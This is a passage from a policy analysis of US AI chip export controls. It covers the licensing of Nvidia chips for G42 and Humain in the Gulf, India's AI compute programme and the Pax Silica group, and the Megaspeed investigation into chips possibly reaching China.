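Commerce took six months to approve chips for G42. On 19 November 2025, during a visit to Washington by the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, it authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. G42's allowance was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year in its share of the preliminary agreement. A GB300 is more than twice as powerful as an H100, so either licence alone exceeded the Diffusion Rule's default limit for an entire country.

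The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" without listing any. It said that BIS would monitor compliance and was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were still open when officials announced the sale.

The Middle East Institute's January 2026 memo treated the approvals as a precedent and a central part of what it called "compute diplomacy". G42, a local company, could now hold chips in its own name. Until then, the chips licensed for the UAE that Microsoft described had gone to Microsoft, an American company.

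In February 2026 G42 announced its own security standards, the Assurance Compute Framework, as part of Pax Silica, a US-led supply chain group. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Democratic minority on the Senate banking committee, objects that this lets a company once considered for the Entity List define the standards by which others will judge it. The objection is partly fair. It is useful for a buyer to write down its procedures, but they give outsiders little assurance until somebody else checks them, and neither government has published the results of any check.

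### Licence-free access from July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS replaced much of this case-by-case licensing with a list of approved buyers. It gave its reasons in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), starting with decades of cooperation against Iran and the groups Iran supports. It added that the Emiratis had done much to help the United States in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the strikes on Iran that the United States and Israel began in February 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). BIS then called the UAE "a major source of foreign direct investment in the United States", worth over $1 trillion. It also noted that the UAE was the largest American trading partner in the Middle East, had been a Major Defense Partner since 2024, and had built up its own export controls.

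The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presented the change as a reward for wartime help. BIS's wording supports that reading but does not show how much the war mattered compared with the money. Distance from China, the main demand of 2023 and 2024, appears only indirectly, in the UAE's commitment to stop sensitive goods from being diverted.

BIS took the UAE out of Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover concerns over chemical, biological and missile technology, and added it to A:5, whose members get the most generous licence exceptions. On its own, this would have ended the enforced licence requirement for AI chips going to most buyers in the UAE. BIS therefore kept that requirement for the UAE but exempted particular buyers.

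| Buyer in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced AI chips? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | State-owned companies and government contractors do not share the exemption |
| G42 and Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 | Must become US companies by then or apply for approval |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No | May also receive other controlled goods, such as thermal cameras for guarding sites |
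| MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm | Yes | BIS "intends to favorably review" applications involving it |
| Any other company | Yes | May ask to join the list; the Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days |

American chips can go to the UAE without a licence only if the recipient and every end user are on the list, so a Dubai company that is not on it still needs a licence. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), both notes by law firms, explain these conditions. Many newspapers wrongly reported that the whole country could now buy the chips freely.

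The rule sets no limit on how many chips the buyers on the list can purchase. BIS can no longer attach new conditions to each order or hold one up, and because it expects about 50 fewer applications a year, it will also know less about who is buying what. The ordinary bans on certain uses and users still apply, and BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities. One officer's office would find it hard to keep track of the chips on a campus designed for millions of them, though BIS may have undisclosed arrangements with G42.

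Under the rule, the Commerce Secretary consults the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser when adding names. The Defense Department, which normally has a say in export licences, has no part in the process.

The expiry date is BIS's main remaining leverage over G42. According to Mattone (2026), *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, G42 may buy the most advanced processors without limit but has nine months to become a US company. The rule does not define a US company. If registering a parent company in Delaware were enough, G42 could meet the condition while Sheikh Tahnoon kept control. A stricter reading might require American owners or managers, in which case the UAE would be handing over what Microsoft calls its sovereign AI company. Either way, American law would apply to G42's conduct everywhere, including how it serves customers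 from its data centres in other countries. This is a much larger concession than dropping Huawei, and it would outlast any single shipment of chips.

The April 2027 date also restores some of the leverage lost through licence-free access, because a company halfway through a 1-gigawatt project will still need chips after that.

### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia's national AI company, Humain, was founded in May 2025, so it had no earlier Chinese ties of its own to cut. It began as a company of the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Aramco, the state oil company, has since bought 49% of it for $2.6 billion, as Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reported in November 2026. That price values Humain at about $5.3 billion, which is small compared with its plans.

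Saudi Arabia also offered mostly money. Its crown prince promised in May 2025 to invest $600 billion in the United States, and raised the figure to nearly $1 trillion at the White House that November. On the day of the licences, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and Elon Musk announced that his company xAI would build a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain. Humain's licence covered about one seventeenth of the chips it planned to buy.

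In late 2025, Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, reportedly ruled out buying equipment from Huawei. His public promise binds only Humain, and Washington has not published any licence term that matches it. Huawei has run a cloud region in Riyadh since 2023, and other Saudi companies and ministries remain free to use it. The promise protects the American chips in Humain's data centres but does little to move the kingdom away from Chinese technology.

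The public knows even less about the security conditions in Saudi Arabia than in the UAE. Commerce used the same phrase about rigorous requirements for both companies and gave no separate terms for Humain. Who operates the chips depends on the project. Humain runs some systems itself, and others are for American companies. *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, 2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts in an expansion announced in October 2026 will go to an unnamed US customer. Humain's AMD systems already serve users "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), so checks on remote customers matter there as much as physical security.

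Saudi Arabia does not have the UAE's new status. BIS did not mention it in the July 2026 rule, and it remains in Country Group D:4. Advanced AI chips going there still need a licence whoever buys them, so Amazon can equip a data centre in Abu Dhabi without asking BIS but needs a licence to equip one in Riyadh. BIS presumes approval for most such applications, but it could ask Riyadh for more before dropping the licence requirement, which lets it delay exports. The reasons BIS gave for favouring the UAE suggest it might ask for more help against Iran, since Saudi Arabia has also promised close to a trillion dollars but BIS has not credited it with comparable help there.

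### How much is running

Announcements in both countries run far ahead of working machines. The table separates the two as far as public information allows.

| Project | Size | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s, with licences for 60,400 more | The first amount was in the country by November 2025 |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 200 MW | Promised for 2026 |
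| Stargate UAE, complete | 1,000 MW | Under construction; projected for early 2028 |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | 4,000 MW | Planned |
| Humain with AMD and Cisco | AMD MI355X systems | Live since August 2026 |
| Humain with Nvidia | About 27,000 chips, up to 84 MW | Due to start in the last quarter of 2026 |
| Humain with xAI | 500 MW | Announced in November 2025 |

Epoch AI still described Stargate UAE as under construction on 18 November 2026. Three weeks earlier, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that G42 expected the first 200 megawatts to operate before the end of the year. The UAE has some of the newest chips. Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* links to an announcement by the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, that a first batch had arrived, though this doesn't show that the chips are running in a cluster yet.

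Saudi Arabia's new capacity came first from AMD, not Nvidia. The US Commerce Department set the limit as the "equivalent" of a number of Nvidia chips, which allows for chips from other makers. Combs (2026), in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, adds that Amazon's cloud project in the kingdom was due to launch in 2026. Humain's October plan with Nvidia is more believable in size than its earlier ones. If the plan's 27,000 chips were GB300s, they would use most of the November 2025 licence.

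No Gulf site yet has as much power as the DayOne data centre in Malaysia. Washington has given Malaysia far less attention and, until November 2026, enforced no chip licence requirement on Malaysian companies. This suggests that the licence system slowed the Gulf down, although construction also started earlier at the Malaysian site and there was no war nearby.

Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to hold about two million H100-equivalents in 2028, a tenth of all the AI compute that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. At the same ratio of chips to power, the full campus would hold ten million. World capacity has been growing so fast that both figures will be a much smaller share of the world total by the time the chips are running.

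### Whether China could still benefit

Before the campus announcement in May 2025, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said such a deal could undermine efforts to build AI's future in America. Other critics feared that the chips would end up in China. The National (2025) reported the administration's replies. Sacks argued that a security agreement and checks would easily deal with diversion, because AI hardware is "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase". Lutnick wrote that the US would authorise such data centres only if approved American companies ran them, and named Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business.

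Sacks has a point about smuggling, since the newest Nvidia systems come in racks that weigh more than a tonne, need liquid cooling and can be counted by an inspector. But companies can use chips remotely without smuggling them, and Mattone reports that critics of the July 2026 rule worried that G42 could rent its computing power to Chinese companies. The rule requires every end user of a licence-free chip to be on the approved list, but it does not specify whether a customer who logs in from another country counts as an end user. The assurance agreement forbids Chinese firms to train models using Microsoft's technology, but Microsoft has not said that this ban also covers chips that G42 buys for itself.

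Lutnick's reply is also out of date. He listed only American companies as operators, but fourteen months later BIS added G42 and Core42 to the licence-free list, so chips can now go to data centres that Emirati companies own and run. The requirement to become American may be meant to address this, but chips can arrive for nine months before it takes effect.

A third way for China to benefit is to get technology other than chips from Emirati companies. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies had gathered information in 2022 suggesting that G42 gave flight software technology to Huawei, and that China used it to improve its air-to-air missiles. *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, argued that this should slow AI exports to the Gulf. If the intelligence is right,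 it is the most serious evidence against G42, because it concerns military use and not just a business tie. It dates from at least a year before G42 broke with its Chinese suppliers. American agencies already had the information when the Biden administration licensed chips for Microsoft's Emirati data centres, though the administration did not license any for G42 to hold itself.

Core42 has defended the July decision. Al Kaissi, now its chief executive, called some of the commentary inaccurate and argued that the UAE's higher status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The best argument for his view is that G42 would lose more than it gained by helping China. G42 has tied its growth to American chips, its cloud to Microsoft and its largest project to OpenAI. It would lose all three if it were caught, and the Chinese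 market could offer it little in return. This deterrent works only if G42 is likely to be caught, so the lack of public information about inspections matters more than the lack of information about any other condition.

Congress may yet tighten the terms. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026 strengthened the case of lawmakers who want new chip controls in the annual defence bill. One of their proposals, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the Carnegie study on compute, told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts, probably with more attention to compliance and fewer splashy announcements.

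### The Trump family's business with Abu Dhabi

Another objection is that the UAE put money into the Trump family's business as well as the American economy. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee made this case, relying mostly on newspaper investigations. Four days before the inauguration in January 2025, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's envoy to the Middle East, at least $31 million. Xiao and G42's general counsel joined World Liberty's board.

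In May 2025 MGX, which the Democrats say Sheikh Tahnoon controls, used World Liberty's new digital dollar, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The issuer of such a token holds the customers' dollars and keeps the interest. The Democrats cite a Bloomberg estimate that a 4% return on the $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year, of which about $30 million would go to the Trump family.

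They then list ten decisions since January 2025 that helped the UAE, including the end of the Diffusion Rule, the campus agreement and the November 2025 licences. They say the sequence raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. The White House and World Liberty have denied any link between the investment and chip policy.

The list alone is weak evidence. The end of the Diffusion Rule lifted the limits on most of the world, and a payment from Abu Dhabi does not explain why Humain received the same 35,000 chips as G42 on the same day. The administration also stated openly why it wanted Gulf money and Gulf customers for American companies. Yet a president whose family earns tens of millions of dollars from a foreign official has a conflict of interest, whether or not it changed a decision. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, because the officials bargained in private and did not publish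 the conditions.

The July 2026 rule made the suspicion harder to dismiss. The sentence quoted in the table above gives favourable treatment to one investment firm, MGX. BIS did not explain why, or why MGX should not apply to join the list like other companies. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called on Lutnick to testify about it. A possible innocent explanation is that MGX invests in data centres jointly with American companies, so its applications would come up often. If that was the reason, BIS could have said so.

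### Data centres within range of Iran

The war that earned the UAE its new status also showed the danger of putting so much compute there. Abu Dhabi lies across the Gulf from Iran, within range of its drones and missiles. In March 2026 Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. The guards and alarms that the Diffusion Rule required do not protect against missiles.

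A large cluster is a tempting target because it concentrates so much value in one place. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Stargate UAE at $37.9 billion, and its main user would be one of the best-known American AI companies. An attacker could stop the cluster by cutting off its power or cooling, without destroying the processors. A hurried evacuation could also leave chips and stored model weights less well guarded than usual.

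The companies have responded mainly by continuing their projects. Amazon still planned to open its Saudi cloud project in 2026, and construction of Stargate UAE continued. Humain and Nvidia enlarged their plans in October, well after the strikes. These decisions are some evidence that people with money at stake consider the risk acceptable, but the evidence is limited because Gulf state companies pay for much of the building and G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE. If a strike hit the site, OpenAI would lose computing power it was counting on, but the Emiratis would bear most of the loss of the hardware.

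Cloud companies can also reduce the damage by keeping copies of data and models elsewhere and moving customers to other regions. This is easier for a chatbot with users around the world than for an Emirati ministry whose data has to stay in the country. During a long training run, a developer could regularly save the model's state and store it abroad. It would then lose only the work done since the last copy, but would still need to find an equally large cluster to continue on.

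The risk of attack also changes the bargain between the US and the UAE. The UAE offered help in the war and got easier access to chips. The more American companies depend on computing power in Abu Dhabi, the more Washington has to lose if the UAE comes under attack, and the stronger the Emirati claim on American air defences.

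## India: chip access through trade terms and a US-led supply chain group

India has never had to bargain for chips the way the UAE did. The 2023 controls covered three country groups, and India is in none of them, so Indian companies could buy Nvidia's best processors without a US licence. The Diffusion Rule would have ended that by putting India in its middle group, but the US dropped the rule before its limits took effect. When BIS added new licence requirements in November 2026, it named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but not India.

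India's diplomatic position changed more than its legal one. In February 2025, a month after BIS published the Diffusion Rule, President Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi met in Washington and launched COMPACT, an initiative on defence, trade and technology (joint statement reproduced on narendramodi.in, 2025). A tariff dispute then strained relations for most of a year. On 6 February 2026 the two governments announced a trade framework that explicitly mentions AI chips, and on 20 February India joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group. Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) described the signing as further evidence that the two countries were resetting ties.

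### The government's chips

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees, over $1 billion. The Mission mostly does not buy chips. It signs up private data-centre companies, which import the processors, and pays part of the bill when approved start-ups, universities and public bodies rent them. By March 2026 these companies had committed 38,231 processors, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip that Nvidia and AMD sell for AI.)

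Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) lists Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google as the makers of the chips. Ten companies offered 18,693 chips in the first bidding round, including 12,896 H100s. The third round added 3,850 more, including 1,050 of Google's Trillium TPUs, according to ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*. Buying from five makers gives India some protection against Nvidia's prices and waiting lists, but not against BIS export controls, because all five are American. The government's own Digital India website describes GPUs as "primarily manufactured in one country" without naming it. The description could fit either Taiwan, where the factories are, or the United States, which controls the sales.

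The government advertises a price of about 65 rupees per GPU-hour, or roughly 70 US cents. An essay on veda.ng objects that this is close to the bids for entry-level chips, while an H100 costs more than twice as much. The objection is only partly right, because the bids are prices before the government subsidy. Business Standard reports an average winning bid of nearly 115 rupees after three rounds, and around 140 for an H100. If the government pays about 40%, as veda.ng reports, the average user pays about 69 rupees and an H100 user about 84, which is still very cheap.

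Few of the chips are in use. The essay cites an Economic Times report that providers had committed 33,099 GPUs, that the Mission had assigned 12,638 of them to users, and that users were running 7,418, or 22% of those committed. In August 2026 a minister told parliament that the Mission had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The whole pool could supply that many hours in ten days. The total apparently leaves out the companies building large models, since one of them, Sarvam AI, reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours. Sarvam has since released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters.

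In response, the government will buy five years of computing time from the winners of the latest bidding round, for 10,000 more chips, and hand it out as people apply. It is also likely to encourage providers to sell capacity at commercial rates to anyone in the world until Indian demand picks up.

Selling computing capacity abroad could subject India to American controls it has so far avoided. ProKerala's *US targets China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule covers equipment for data centres in third countries that provide significant computing capacity to companies based in China and other D:5 countries. An Indian provider that rented its idle H100s to Chinese customers could need a licence for its next shipment.

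### Private data centres

Private companies plan to build far more than the Mission has. Google said in October 2025 that it would invest $15 billion over five years in an AI data-centre hub at Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, and in December Microsoft promised $17.5 billion for cloud and AI in India. Reliance, the country's largest conglomerate, is planning a gigawatt-scale site at Jamnagar in Gujarat. To attract more foreign builders, the government has offered them a tax break until 2047, Business Standard (2026) reports.

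The Diffusion Rule's default limit would have been tight for these plans. Stargate UAE should hold about two million H100-equivalents in one gigawatt. At that density, the 50,000 H100s allowed to India over three years would use about 25 megawatts. Google and Microsoft could have avoided the limit with their own authorisations, while Reliance and the IndiaAI providers would have had to share it or accept the full security conditions. So the end of the rule helped Indian-owned companies more than American ones operating in India.

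### What the trade text says about chips

The White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026) sets out a framework for an interim trade agreement. Most of it concerns tariffs, including an American rate of 18% on Indian goods. Chips appear in one sentence, which states that the two countries "will significantly increase trade in technology products", including GPUs and other goods used in data centres. India also intends to buy $500 billion of American energy, aircraft, precious metals, technology products and coking coal over five years.

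In a separate passage on economic security, the two countries agree to take complementary actions against the "non-market policies of third parties", which in practice means China's, and to cooperate on investment reviews and export controls. The text gives no details of this cooperation. It could mean that India helps trace chips that leave its territory, or only that officials meet.

The statement gives no number of chips and no security standard for data centres. The United States doesn't promise to keep sales to India free of licences. The only licensing promise is India's agreement to remove restrictive import licensing for American information technology. The statement records an intention to trade in chips but leaves Washington free to restrict them, so it offers little assurance to a country worried about future access.

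India also resisted firmer wording. A White House fact sheet published a few days later described India as having "committed" to the $500 billion of purchases. After controversy in India, the White House revised the fact sheet, and New Delhi said the joint statement remained the basis for the agreement, according to Devdiscourse's *India-US joint statement remains basis for interim trade agreement* (2026).

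The agreement is still unsigned. Later in February, the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs on which the framework was based, and Trump replaced them with a 10% levy on all countries, The Wire reported. On 3 November the White House listed India among the trade deals Trump had secured, although IANS's *White House lists India among trade deals 'secured' by Trump* (2026) noted that the deal was unsigned. India's commerce secretary, Rajesh Agrawal, said on 18 November that talks were nearly complete but that signing had to wait for Washington's new tariff framework (webindia123's *India-US trade deal signing awaits new US tariff framework, says Commerce Secretary* (2026)). The two sides were still negotiating at the end of the month, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India-US Trade Pact and Tariffs* (2026). Indian companies kept importing chips throughout because their access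 never depended on the agreement.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a group of governments, convened by the US State Department, that want the minerals, energy, chips and data centres behind AI to come from countries they trust. Kertai (2026), in *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, counts seven founders and 25 signatories by August 2026. The Hudson Institute (2026) lists Qatar and the UAE as the eighth and ninth to sign.

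| Date | Who signed the declaration |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, United Kingdom, Australia, Israel |
| January 2026 | Qatar, then the UAE |
| By 20 February 2026 | Greece |
| 20 February 2026 | India |
| April 2026 | Philippines |
| By late June 2026 | 24 signatories in all |
| By August 2026 | 25 signatories in all |

The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) also lists Argentina, Kazakhstan, Germany and the Netherlands as Pax Silica members by the June summit. Malaysia, Brazil and Saudi Arabia are not on its list. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) gives the membership as 35, but 35 is the number of countries that signed a separate statement on AI at the summit.

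The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* is about a page and a half long and consists almost entirely of beliefs and intentions. Its signatories "encourage" partnerships in software, models, chips, minerals and energy. They want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to act against dumping and overcapacity, the usual complaints about Chinese industry, though they don't mention China. On chips, the most useful line for India is that members will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. In return, they recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce one another's rules protecting sensitive technology. The declaration isn't binding, and it has no deadlines, quantities, penalties or body to settle disputes.

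India and the United States also issued a joint statement on the day India signed, reprinted in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement* (2026). The two governments intend to "cooperate on development and access to compute and processors for AI", but they use the stronger word "pledge" when they promise to adopt rules that advance innovation and investment. They also want to move beyond the "paralysis of fear", and they describe failing to lead in AI, rather than the advance of AI itself, as a significant risk. If India kept strictly to the pledge on regulation, it would have less room to require safety tests of American models, but the wording is so loose that almost any law could satisfy it.

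In June, 35 countries signed a milder version of the February text. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published it as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories "support" innovation-friendly policies, whereas India had pledged them, and the new text omits the line about fear. Presumably some of the 35 would not have signed the February text because they had their own AI laws to defend.

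Membership has not protected countries from export controls. BIS put Singapore, a founding member, on the November 2026 list. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, said the reason was that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had served as transshipment networks, through which goods pass on their way to other places. By that reasoning, India's membership had little to do with its absence from the list, and it was left off because American officials worried less about chips leaking through it.

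Pax Silica could still lead to concrete commitments. Middle East AI News reports that the UAE has proposed a shared system for verifying where American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. If members adopted it, India would have to choose for the first time between opening its data centres to these checks and staying out of a system that Washington might come to expect trusted buyers to join.

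### The American AI Exports Program

The US government would also like to sell India more than chips. On 23 July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which directed the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies propose export packages that must include chips, servers, networking, cloud services, systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures, and applications for a purpose such as health care or farming. The companies must also name their target countries and say who will build, own and run the data centres. Packages the government selects can get help from American diplomats and federal loans or guarantees, but they must still comply with export controls.

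The order's stated aim is to spread American technology and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. This nearly reverses the Diffusion Rule's approach, since officials now promote sales that that rule would have rationed. At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced that leading companies from partner countries could join the packages. An Indian cloud company might then be a supplier as well as a customer.

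Neither the February trade framework nor the joint AI statement mentions the program, although the 35 countries said in June that they would explore exporting "our AI stack" together. India has reason to be careful about buying chips, cloud and models from one American group, because it would then depend on that group for all three. By contrast, the IndiaAI Mission takes chips from American companies but rents them out through Indian ones, such as Yotta and Tata Communications, and lets Indian developers keep the rights to the models they train. Buying the whole package would give India a working system sooner, though, and the Mission's idle chips suggest that Indian start-ups and ministries may need usable applications more than processors.

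### Autonomy and American supply

Indian governments have long tried to preserve what they call strategic autonomy, the freedom to work with rival powers without joining either side. Joining a US-led group on chips is in some tension with that tradition, and Indian analysts disagree about how much this matters.

Supporters start with India's dependence on China. *India Joins Pax Silica*, published by India's World, describes how Chinese cuts in supplies of rare earth magnets disrupted Indian car and electronics makers. India wants other sources of minerals as much as it wants chips. ISAS (2026), the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, sees a fair exchange in which the US gets a large market and deep engineering talent and India gets more advanced AI. Supporters see little value in autonomy if it leaves India without compute or magnets.

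Sceptics doubt that the new commitments amount to much. The Takshashila Institution's *India Formally Joins the Pax Silica* (2026) supports coordination among trusted partners but calls the group's fact sheet "heavy on announcements and light on executable policy". A tougher objection is that India would be replacing one dependence with another. India relies too heavily on one place or source for advanced AI chips, even though its IT secretary, S. Krishnan, argued at the June summit that countries should avoid such dependence for critical technology (South Asian Herald (2026)).

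Indian chip factories won't end the country's reliance on American chips soon. The government has approved 12 semiconductor projects worth 1.64 trillion rupees (roughly $18 billion), and three are in commercial production, but India does not make cutting-edge chips at scale. The Mission already practises a more realistic form of autonomy, which combines Indian ownership of data centres and models, chips from several American makers, and agreements with other governments, such as the AI cooperation statement with Japan that PMIndia has published. This approach limits what any one company can do to India, but it does little to protect against a US export order from BIS.

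### What India conceded and what it could refuse

So far India has conceded little in return for access to chips. It has said it intends to buy American goods, promised to loosen its import rules, pledged to regulate AI lightly and agreed to talk about export controls. Most of these commitments are vague, and the import promises are part of an unsigned agreement. Washington has not publicly asked India to accept American inspectors, limit its customers or remove Chinese equipment, and no Indian company faces a deadline to become American, as G42 does. Keeping its distance from China also required little change from India, which had restricted Chinese investment in April 2020, shortly before fighting broke out on their shared border.

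The simplest explanation for why India could refuse more than the UAE is that Washington had nothing to withhold. The UAE needed licences, so Washington could bargain over each approval, but Indian buyers already had the chips and could keep buying them if talks failed. India's size probably helped too. The White House wants to announce $500 billion in sales, which gives it a reason to accept softer wording, and American chip companies employ many of the design engineers whom India brings to Pax Silica.

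BIS could add India to the list quickly. It released the November 2026 rule on a Monday, and the rule was in force by Thursday. If India were added, the existing exemption for companies with American headquarters would let Google and Microsoft keep equipping their Indian sites, while Reliance, Yotta and the other Indian providers would have to apply for licences. The February framework would give New Delhi few ways to respond, because it allows either country to modify its commitments if the other changes its tariffs but has no such clause for export controls.

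## Megaspeed and the evidence that chips reach China through third countries

American worries about chips leaking to China centre on Southeast Asia, and especially on Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. It bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, and one of its main customers was a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Investigators in the United States, Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia have tried to find out where Megaspeed's chips went, but none of their governments has publicly established that any reached China.

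### Smuggling, foreign branches and remote access

Chinese companies can get advanced American chips without an American licence by having them smuggled in. Someone outside China buys the chips, usually by lying about who will use them, and ships them on to China. This breaks US law, and the lie often also breaks the law of the country where the buyer tells it.

A Chinese company can also buy chips through a foreign branch and keep them abroad. BIS has required a licence for this since October 2023, though the requirement was in doubt for a year after May 2025.

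With remote access, a Chinese company rents time on chips that someone else owns. This was generally lawful until the rule of November 2026.

People often treat these routes as the same because a Chinese developer can train the same model by any of them, but evidence for one can count against another. For example, a contract to rent out chips in a Malaysian data centre suggests that the parties expected the chips to be in Malaysia. To show smuggling, an investigator needs evidence that a machine is missing from where it should be or has turned up in China.

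### What Megaspeed bought, and for whom

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to a Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today (*Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). It reportedly bought $4.6–4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware, including more than 136,000 GPUs (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*, 2026). India's national AI programme had lined up less than a third as many GPUs by March 2026.

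Reuters obtained internal records of 110 contracts, deposits, loans and other entries from 2024 and 2025, totalling $13.3 billion. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest. The total counts some money more than once because it includes amendments to earlier deals and about $300 million of agreements between Megaspeed's subsidiaries. Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who used all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the US licences that some deals may have needed.

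Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, is the customer that appears most often. The main supplier is Aivres Systems, a Californian company with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023. Several of Megaspeed's purchases from Aivres match its contracts with Apex. Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, recorded an order for 2,248 servers with Nvidia H200 chips, the same as the number of "computing modules" in an agreement with Apex. In July 2025 Speedmatrix recorded an $804 million order for 249 systems with Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Apex's supplementary agreement adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). A rack of 72 such chips performs about 180 petaflops on 16-bit numbers, and 249 times 180 is exactly 44,820. Megaspeed very probably ordered those machines to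 serve Alibaba's subsidiary.

Apex was apparently expected to put up the full price of the hardware in advance. In March 2025 Megaspeed recorded refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440, or about $3.45 million a system in both cases. The GB300 systems that Speedmatrix ordered four months later cost about $3.2 million each. InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters reporting, adds that Apex had prepaid Megaspeed and other contractors about $4.2 billion for computing power in the region.

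This makes it harder to tell renting from buying. A customer that finances the machines and reserves them until 2028 carries much of an owner's risk, and American prosecutors might argue that Alibaba was the real buyer and needed a licence. Megaspeed could answer that chips were scarce and that a small new company could hardly have bought them without a large customer's money. If that is true, the contracts describe a lawful rental business and are weak evidence of smuggling.

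### Four governments investigate

In a joint statement on 16 November, the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave a timeline of the Megaspeed investigation. Commerce opened it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That same month, American agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead. In the statement, it promises to pursue Megaspeed for any crime "that may have occurred", wording that suggests it had not yet brought a case.

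Megaspeed may still have been able to get Nvidia chips after Nvidia put it on its "no sell" list. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which sell finished machines to others, and Megaspeed's $804 million order from Aivres dates from July 2025, a month after the listing. Either Aivres could still supply Megaspeed, or the order was never filled.

Singapore's police and customs service began investigating several firms, including Megaspeed, in February 2025. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), Singapore first learned that Washington was interested in Megaspeed on the day of the American inspection. By then, the two governments had been investigating the company separately for at least four months.

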